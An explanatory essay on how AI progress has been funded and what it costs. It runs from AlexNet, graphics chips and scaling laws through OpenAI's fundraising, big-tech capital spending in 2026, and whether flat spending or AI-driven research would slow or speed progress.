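The claim that nobody would pay for machine intelligence does poorly on this test, though Armstrong and colleagues didn't apply the test to it. The claim would fail if one billionaire changed his mind or one company had an unusually good year. Fish mentioned a possible exception in the 2009 debate when he said that Peter Thiel, a wealthy technology investor, featured prominently in the advertisements for the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel was also one of the institute's main donors.

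The first premise could be true even if the third was false. Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) complains that a small group of technology billionaires has put "a few trillion" into trying to build machines smarter than people, but still expects them to fail.

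## 2012 to 2022: how programming and hardware changed, and whose money changed them

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Its main ideas were more than 20 years old. Over the next ten years Google designed its own chips for such networks, and investors began to fund machine intelligence as an explicit goal, though in 2011 Greg Fish had still been asking why anyone would want to.

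### Weights instead of rules

To make a conventional program recognise cats, a programmer has to write rules for what a cat looks like, and nobody has found rules that work for a cat seen from behind or half hidden by a sofa. With a neural network, the programmer writes only a general calculation, whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The computer sets the weights by working through examples.

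AlexNet had 650,000 units in eight layers, and 60 million weights. Each unit multiplied its inputs by weights, added up the products and passed on the total, or zero if the total was negative. The first layer received the brightness of the pixels. The last produced a score for each of 1,000 categories, and the computer converted the scores into probabilities.

The weights start as small random numbers, so the first guesses are no better than chance. In one training step, the computer runs 128 labelled photographs through the network and checks how much probability each right answer received. It then calculates the loss, which is larger when the right answers received less probability. Next, it uses backpropagation, working from the last layer to the first, to calculate how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Finally, it moves each weight slightly in the direction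 that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next 128 photographs.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a network with a single weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The network's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4. At this point, raising the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 8 per unit. The computer multiplies that rate by a small step size, say 0.01, and adds the result to the weight, which becomes 0.58. The output is now 1.16 and the loss about 3.4. Another few dozen steps would bring the output very close to 3.

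In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe training a network by going through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, in roughly 840,000 steps. They adjusted the step size by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the network stopped improving.

The researchers still chose the number of layers, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the photographs. So Fish was right that people choose the problem and supply the correct answers. But people no longer had to explain how to get from a photograph to its answer, and the programs became very short. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe six networks that made up 95 percent of the demand for neural networks in Google's data centres. Each took between 100 and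 1,500 lines of code and had between 5 million and 100 million weights.

Much of the expense of AI therefore moved from programmers to examples and arithmetic, and arithmetic was getting cheaper.

### Why game chips suited the arithmetic

To run one layer of a network, a computer multiplies a large table of weights by a list of inputs. That takes millions of multiplications, and hardly any of them depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this because it has a few powerful cores built for long sequences of varied instructions, and it spends much of its time moving data to and from memory through a narrow channel.

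A graphics chip has to work out the colour of a million or more pixels many times a second, with much the same short calculation for each. Engineers therefore gave it hundreds of simple arithmetic units that work side by side. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

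Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a model that had gone on sale in 2010 for about $500. At full speed the pair could do about 3 trillion operations a second, roughly as many as Moravec had credited to Deep Blue. The network was too large for one card's memory, so he put half on each, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

In the contest, each program could name five categories for a photograph, and the judges counted an error if none of the five was right. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network, of the kind that took five to six days to train on equipment a student could afford, had an error rate of 18.2 percent, still eight points below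 the runner-up's.

### Google's chip

Google's engineers discussed special chips for their data centres as early as 2006. They decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity, and, as Jouppi and colleagues put it, "it's hard to improve on free". They changed their minds in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech.

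Google's engineers designed, built and installed a new chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. It had 65,536 small multipliers in a square grid, and it saved space and energy by working with short whole numbers. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the graphics chips and ordinary processors of the time. But they were Google engineers testing their own chip on Google's own programs, whose strict time limits put graphics chips at a disadvantage. The first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained, so Google kept buying graphics chips for training.

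### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Researchers had derived backpropagation several times by the 1980s, and in 1989 they combined it with the type of network that AlexNet later used. Most of their colleagues ignored the approach for two more decades. The popular AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited rule-based programs, and ordinary processors were too slow for networks with many layers.

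Some engineers built neural network chips in the 1990s, but the chips had no consumer market, so nobody paid to develop later generations. Graphics chips had millions of buyers, and Hooker calls their usefulness for neural networks a "fluke".

If Hooker is right, the date of the breakthrough depended partly on an accident, which counts against the belief that technology develops on its own timetable. The accident probably matters less to whether the breakthrough would have happened at all. Once Google had a commercial reason, it needed only 15 months to produce a suitable chip, so a determinist can argue that some company would eventually have done this without any help from games. But a company needs evidence that large networks work before it designs a chip for them, and researchers had produced much of that evidence on graphics cards. Nobody can say how long it would have taken without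 games, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

*First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, points out that researchers also influence hardware, because writing programs for a new kind of chip helps create a market for it. After 2012 this happened on a large scale, and it made the field harder to redirect. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If machine intelligence needs a different design, much of the money spent on present hardware will have bought machines unsuited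 to it.

### Grants, games and advertisements

Public research grants came first. After funding collapsed in 1969, a few academics, including Hinton, kept working on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is partly funded by governments, started a programme under him on how brains and machines perceive. The grants were small compared with Strategic Computing's billion dollars. Some of the researchers hoped to explain intelligence, but the funders were paying for research on perception and had no plan to build an intelligent machine. Without such grants, there might have been few people in 2012 who knew how to train a deep network.

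People who bought video games paid far more, though they wanted better pictures and had no intention of funding AI. Nvidia used some of the proceeds to develop CUDA, a system released in 2007 that let programmers run general calculations on its graphics cards. The company hoped to attract scientific customers, and Krizhevsky used the system for a program he named cuda-convnet. When Michael Vassar argued in 2009 that the world would pay for machine intelligence without meaning to, he counted only research budgets. Including spending on video games would have strengthened his case.

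The next source of money was advertising, which provided most of Google's revenue. Google built the TPU to keep voice search affordable, the kind of narrow purpose that Fish had recommended. But the same chips handled translation and search ranking, and they ran AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go. A method that improved one task usually improved the others. So Fish was right about what companies wanted, but wrong to assume that providing it would not advance AI in general.

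Google deliberately spent some of its advertising money on machine intelligence. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build general intelligence, reportedly for more than $500 million. Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's donor, had been one of DeepMind's first investors. DeepMind had little revenue and no obvious way to earn back the price soon.

### What ten times the compute buys

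By the late 2010s, researchers were getting better results mainly by making networks larger and training them on more data, which raised the question of how much improvement a given amount of money would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, answered it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that came next. A loss of 3 means that the right token typically received a probability of about 5 percent.

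Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 weights and 1.5 billion. They found that the shape of the network made little difference. Loss depended mostly on the number of weights, the amount of text and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. When they balanced the first two as well as they could, the loss followed a simple curve over eight orders of magnitude of compute:

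L = (C₀/C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it cuts the loss by 11 percent. The next cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much again. If the first model costs $1 million to train (an invented figure) and the price of computing stays the same, the costs rise like this:

| Training compute | Loss, compared with the first model | Cost |
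|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1 million |
| 10 times | 89% | $10 million |
| 100 times | 79% | $100 million |
| 1,000 times | 71% | $1 billion |

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, and cheaper chips help only slowly. If the price of computing halves every two years, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait almost seven years to buy ten times as much compute.

The curve doesn't predict what a model can do. Cutting a loss of 3 by 11 percent raises the typical probability of the right token from 5 percent to about 7 percent, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the model could write a working program. But the curve did make spending less risky. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a similar curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that it predicted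 the large model's loss accurately. Investors in 2011 had no such forecast, whereas ten years later developers could at least show how much the loss would fall.

In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Faster chips and more data did help, but waiting provided only a small part of the extra computing. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly six per weight per token. After eight years of hardware progress, the Nvidia V100 chips it used were up to 80 times as fast as Krizhevsky's cards. Even at full speed, the job needed some 29,000 chip-days, against about 12 for AlexNet, the network in the 2012 paper, so somebody had to pay for more than 2,000 times as much chip time.

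### A floor, and a better balance

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any new compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, which turned out to be wrong.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted their results with this formula:

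L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, its penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.22 for data, or 0.27 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are about 0.09 and 0.14, or 0.23 in total. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and took much less compute to run. By the same formula, a model with well-balanced size and data could have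 matched Gopher with roughly a third of the training compute.

This is an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. It shows that an idea can replace a good deal of money, though DeepMind had to pay to train all those models to find it.

Including the floor, E, also changes the worked example. The exponent of 0.05 comes from fitting a curve that falls towards zero, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that leaving out the floor makes the exponent look much too small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above the floor. The higher figure uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues rechecked the Chinchilla results. Besiroglu and Erdil later helped write the Mechanize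 essay on inevitability.

On these figures, ten times the compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the reducible loss. That is a larger percentage than the 11 percent above, but it applies only to the reducible part, which at Chinchilla's size is about a tenth of the total. The total loss would therefore fall by about 3 percent. On either set of figures, each further improvement of the same proportion takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

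Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement about model size to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. Kaplan's team left out the weights that encode the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model, and most of their models were small. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both laws, and its recommended ratio of data to weights differs from Chinchilla's by up to a hundredfold for the largest models. Many developers now ignore such ratios and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, deliberately train small models on far more text than recommended, because a small model is cheaper to run. All of the revised laws still show diminishing returns, and like the originals, they are fitted curves that can fail outside the range researchers have tested.

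### OpenAI asks for billions

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from donors. By March 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would not be enough. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to "invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computing and staff. It reached this conclusion ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their curve.

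Its leaders knew of no legal structure that would let them raise so much and keep to their mission, so they invented one. A new company, OpenAI LP, could take money from investors, but the original nonprofit controlled it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore collect up to $1 billion. If we ignore smaller payouts and the long wait, that is a fair bet at odds of 1 in 100. (OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured again in 2025.)

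The company then had about 100 employees and no commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Its first investors included the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. They were probably paying for the chance of machine intelligence.

Microsoft's motives were more mixed. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) described the purpose as "building artificial general intelligence". Microsoft also became OpenAI's only cloud provider, so much of the money was likely to come back as payment for computing. Bass (2019), in a Bloomberg report titled *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, stressed that Microsoft was gaining a prominent customer. The investment was only a start, and Vanian (2019) called it "petty cash"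 in a Fortune article titled *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

OpenAI's leaders believed that machine intelligence was possible and would be enormously valuable, but they still acted as if building it would be difficult. The money was mainly for computing, and a rival using the same methods would also have needed a great deal of computing. A believer in inevitability can answer that OpenAI needed the money only to get there first. The same announcement gives this some support, since it mentions the danger of a competitive race and offers to merge with another organisation to avoid one. But a race between several companies makes it more likely that someone pays without reducing the cost.

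### The uphill argument after ten years

The first premise was that existing programming and hardware couldn't produce machine intelligence. The decade's progress supported the claim about programming, since AI advanced by replacing hand-written rules with learned weights. But Fish had expected engineers to need radically new technologies, and they instead used a training method from the 1980s and graphics cards sold in computer shops. Specialised chips came later and made the work cheaper. In 2022 it was still an open question whether these methods would be enough for machine intelligence.

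The second premise, that the change would take a lot of money over many years, held up well. AlexNet was cheap to train, but it relied on decades of academic work and a chip industry that gamers had paid for. After AlexNet, direct costs rose steeply, and the scaling laws explain why. Fish had guessed that Kurzweil's whole future would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. By 2022, no single AI project had come close to that.

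Only the third premise, that nobody had a good enough reason to pay, clearly failed. First, gamers and advertisers covered much of the cost of learned programs by paying for other things, without being asked whether they wanted machine intelligence, much as Vassar had predicted. Then, from 2014, Google and later OpenAI's backers funded organisations whose stated goal was machine intelligence, which Fish had thought was the least likely way for the premise to fail.

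So the conclusion that machine intelligence won't arise by default may still be true, but it no longer follows from the premises. Until about 2018, the field could advance on the by-products of other industries, and no one had to decide to fund machine intelligence. A model like GPT-3 needed more computing than those by-products could supply, and only a few companies could pay for the next one.

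## 2023 to 2026: what frontier AI costs and whether progress depends on it

Several companies paid for the next model and for many after it. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (lasting assets, now mainly data centres and chips). That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) tally of their reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026, with Amazon spending the most at $220 billion.

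In 1962, I. J. Good estimated that an artificial brain would cost $500 million, which is a little over $5 billion in today's money. The four companies spend that in less than three days, and their total for the year is at the upper end of what Greg Fish expected the whole future Kurzweil predicted to cost.

Their total is only a rough measure of what AI costs. It includes Amazon's spending on warehouses, and cloud customers run plenty of ordinary business software in the new data centres. But the total leaves out Oracle, the Chinese companies and SpaceX, which is now also an AI company.

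### Compared with Apollo and the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of American national income in their most expensive years. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, that would be about 2.3 percent of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. As a share of national income, that one year of spending would be close to the cost of the whole Apollo programme, which was about $26 billion, or a little under 3 percent of one year's national income in the late 1960s.

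The comparison somewhat overstates the AI companies' effort, because they build outside the United States too. They also expect to sell what the data centres produce, whereas Apollo had no customers. Apollo depended on Congress, which began to cut NASA's budget two years before the first Moon landing. The companies didn't need anyone's permission as long as they could pay from their own earnings.

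In 2026 the cash these companies generated no longer covered their capital expenditure. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that from January to September the four companies and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash and spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, a shortfall of $14 billion. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. They had already cut share buybacks by 83 percent.

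The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the big four lost $900 billion of market value in one day in October after they published their results. Alphabet fell 13 percent, Amazon 7 percent and Meta 6 percent.

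These share price falls weaken the argument that "if we don't, somebody else will", because the possible funders aren't fully independent. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta now need money from many of the same investors, who lost confidence in all three at once. Microsoft's shares barely moved, and it was the only one of the four with cash left over that quarter.

### What the developers earn and lose

Most of the public evidence about the cost of developing frontier AI comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the evidence on Anthropic is better. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so journalists rely on investor presentations and anonymous sources.

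| | Anthropic (from its disclosures) | OpenAI (from press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in those months | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion inflow, January to June | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 |
| Cash in hand | $131 billion, before its share sale | more than $100 billion |

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, which got more attention in headlines, was an accounting effect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss mainly to the company's rising value. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders could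 exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and between April and June it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In December 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion of cash that year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast. According to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), the report relied on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances, and Dina's publication couldn't verify it.

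Estimates of OpenAI's latest quarterly loss also differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats The Information's figure of $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times gave $13.5 billion. The higher figure includes shares paid to staff, which the lower one apparently leaves out. By either estimate, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the cost of training a particular model. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Anthropic's filing gives $8.95 billion for all its computing in the first half of 2026, but that figure combines training models with running them for customers.

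Even an accurate price for one training run would leave out most of the cost of the research behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates, including one that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and models it never released. At that ratio, a developer that spent a hypothetical $500 million on computing for its final run would spend $5 billion on computing for all its research and development. Researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies, so the ratio doesn't just reflect waste at OpenAI.

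### What makes the models better

Models improve when developers use more training compute and when they find better methods. Multiplying the compute by the gain in efficiency from better methods gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Doubling both the compute and the efficiency quadruples effective compute.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a lower figure, 3.3-fold, for growth in the total stock of AI chips. Both can be right, because a developer can train its largest model on a growing share of the world's chips or run them for longer. But that share can't increase for ever, so over a long period training compute can't grow much faster than the stock of chips.

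Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more widely, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The 1.5-fold estimate is for small models and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The same researchers estimate 2.5-fold for frontier models, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Others estimate threefold for pretraining, and 3.5-fold or tenfold when they include everything developers do afterwards, such as rewarding the model for solving problems. Companies have also stopped publishing how much compute they use, so recent estimates depend on guesses. In a simple check by Cunningham and colleagues, matching the text prediction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, now takes about a 700th of the training compute it took in 2019, which is an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

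Better methods cost money too, because researchers have to test them, often on models large enough to show whether the improvement will last. Frontier developers have grown their staff two- to threefold a year. Research on how easily more people could replace experimental compute is inconclusive, and this uncertainty causes much of the disagreement over what would happen if spending stopped growing.

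### If spending stopped growing

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If developers stop increasing their spending, compute grows only because chips get cheaper, say by a factor of 1.4 a year. Effective compute then grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year, provided methods keep improving at the old rate.

Growth that multiplies is easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. Log 4.2 divided by log 15 is about 0.53, so cutting the annual growth factor from 15 to 4.2, a drop of almost three-quarters, would slow growth by only about half. A gain that used to take one year would take almost two.

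That is the hopeful case, because it assumes that researchers don't need more computing to find better methods. If their progress slows in proportion to compute growth instead, methods improve by only a factor of 1.26 a year:

| Illustration | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 100% |
| Flat spending, methods unaffected | 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.2 times | 53% |
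| Flat spending, methods slow too | 1.4 times | 1.26 times | 1.8 times | 21% |

Flat spending does not stop progress in either case. But the difference between half the pace and a fifth of it is large, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work with the pessimistic assumption. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their model has two equations, in which growth means growth on a logarithmic scale:

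growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

growth of methods = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up the search for methods, and β how quickly new methods become harder to find. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, putting the second equation into the first gives

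growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which the press reported in 2025 and in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, models reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 rather than 2029. If the models have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

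Whitfill and his co-authors checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same methods, so differences between them should come from compute. A single value of γ fitted the data quite well, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive and call the OpenAI scenario mainly illustrative.

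The more serious limitation is that their model leaves out researchers, both human and artificial, so it assumes away the possibility that AI systems could find better methods fast enough to make up for scarce computing. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecast a milder slowdown. METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in methods partly compensating, and thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

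Horizons have since risen faster than either paper's starting trend. METR's paper extrapolated from o1, an OpenAI model of late 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, models would have reached 16 hours around September 2027. But by June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had cited METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. The faster rise brings the dates in both forecasts forward, but it doesn't refute the claim that progress depends on compute, since spending was also rising very fast.

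The latest plans don't show a slowdown in 2027 either. Bank of America thinks the large cloud companies' capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, about three times its 2026 budget, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. But if the four companies' spending kept growing at its 2026 rate of 84 percent a year, it would exceed the present size of the American economy in a little over six years. Spending growth will therefore have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

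### Whether the revenue covers the next round

Frontier AI might become self-sustaining if customers' payments covered the cost of each new round of models. Developers could then keep working towards machine intelligence without needing anyone to believe in it.

Anthropic has come close to covering all its costs with revenue from customers. Between April and June 2026, its revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs were four times as high. Customers would soon pay for everything if revenue kept growing faster than costs. But revenue growth slowed to about 45 percent over the next three months, and the company went back to a small operating loss. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so a slowdown of this size wouldn't by itself prevent revenue from covering costs.

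Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its present ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Even if Anthropic could spread that over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year, which is more than its third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $68 billion a year. It evidently didn't want to rely on revenue alone, because it raised another $81.3 billion from its share sale in November.

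OpenAI is much further from covering its own costs. It reportedly expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, but also expects to use another $40 billion of cash that year. It has also had trouble raising money. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), it first sought $30 billion, reduced the target to $20 billion and had secured only about $15 billion. Its reserves of over $100 billion would last roughly two more years at the current rate of cash use without new investment.

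The companies that own the data centres need far more revenue than these two developers bring in. One year's investment in equipment and buildings, $730 billion, costs them about $120 billion a year before electricity if they write it off over six years, which is a generous assumption for chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $108 billion a year at their latest rate, and they spend part of it on staff. Cloud companies have other AI customers, and Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from both, so some of the demand for data centres is funded by their owners.

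For now, people who buy advertisements, office software and household goods still pay for much of AI development, as people who bought video games once did. AI may weaken advertising revenue. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, and Google said users were reading its AI summaries instead of clicking through links.

Revenue doesn't yet cover the next round. If outside investors withdrew, developers could keep selling their existing models and use the revenue to train new ones, but they could no longer make each round several times as large as the last. Most forecasts of fast progress depend on that growth.

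### Whether AI research compounds

Progress could also become self-sustaining if AI improved the methods for building AI, as Good expected. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make AI progress keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips.

AI that speeds up research isn't enough by itself, because new ideas may get harder to find at the same time. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

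return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of methods on AI > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 percent. The first, the return to research, measures how much methods improve when research effort increases. The second measures how much research effort increases when AI improves, and the third measures how much AI improves when methods improve. With invented values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the product is 0.58, and progress slows down unless someone adds people or chips. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the second value would rise to 1.2 and the product to 1.15, so progress would speed up without more people or chips.

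Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs on their own. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent would multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15 percent would multiply it by four. The researchers conclude that the acceleration hasn't started, but that AI's effect on research productivity has been growing and could pass the threshold soon.

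The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the calculation. The return to research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming effort triples every year, the return is about 0.4 if methods improve 1.5-fold a year and about 2.1 if they improve tenfold. Both rates of improvement are within the range of published estimates. The threshold falls as the return rises, so with a high enough return, AI research would already have crossed it. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence too, because people are poor at judging how much time a tool saves them.

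An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at tasks a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, but more slowly at most other work. That would speed up AI research but not necessarily lead quickly to machine intelligence.

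Anthropic has published its own measure of how far AI has taken over AI research. In September 2026, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The index also measures how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If the work Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

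The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stall progress, since it sees no sign of a slowdown. It has an interest in investors believing this. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

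Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was. He thinks OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. This is a good challenge to anyone who infers from the amount of code AI writes that research is speeding up. If AI were already multiplying the output of whole laboratories, the increase should also appear in results that are hard to produce by writing more code.

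However, steady results don't prove that nothing has changed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows an idea from epidemics, where the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. For AI, it compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. At 0.8, for example, an improvement of one unit leads to another of 0.8, then 0.64, and the total approaches five units. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before. The first few rounds look much the same at 0.95 as at 1.05, so the feedback can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The paper also points out that progress can be rapid below 1 if it comes from other sources. Rising spending was an obvious one between 2023 and 2026.

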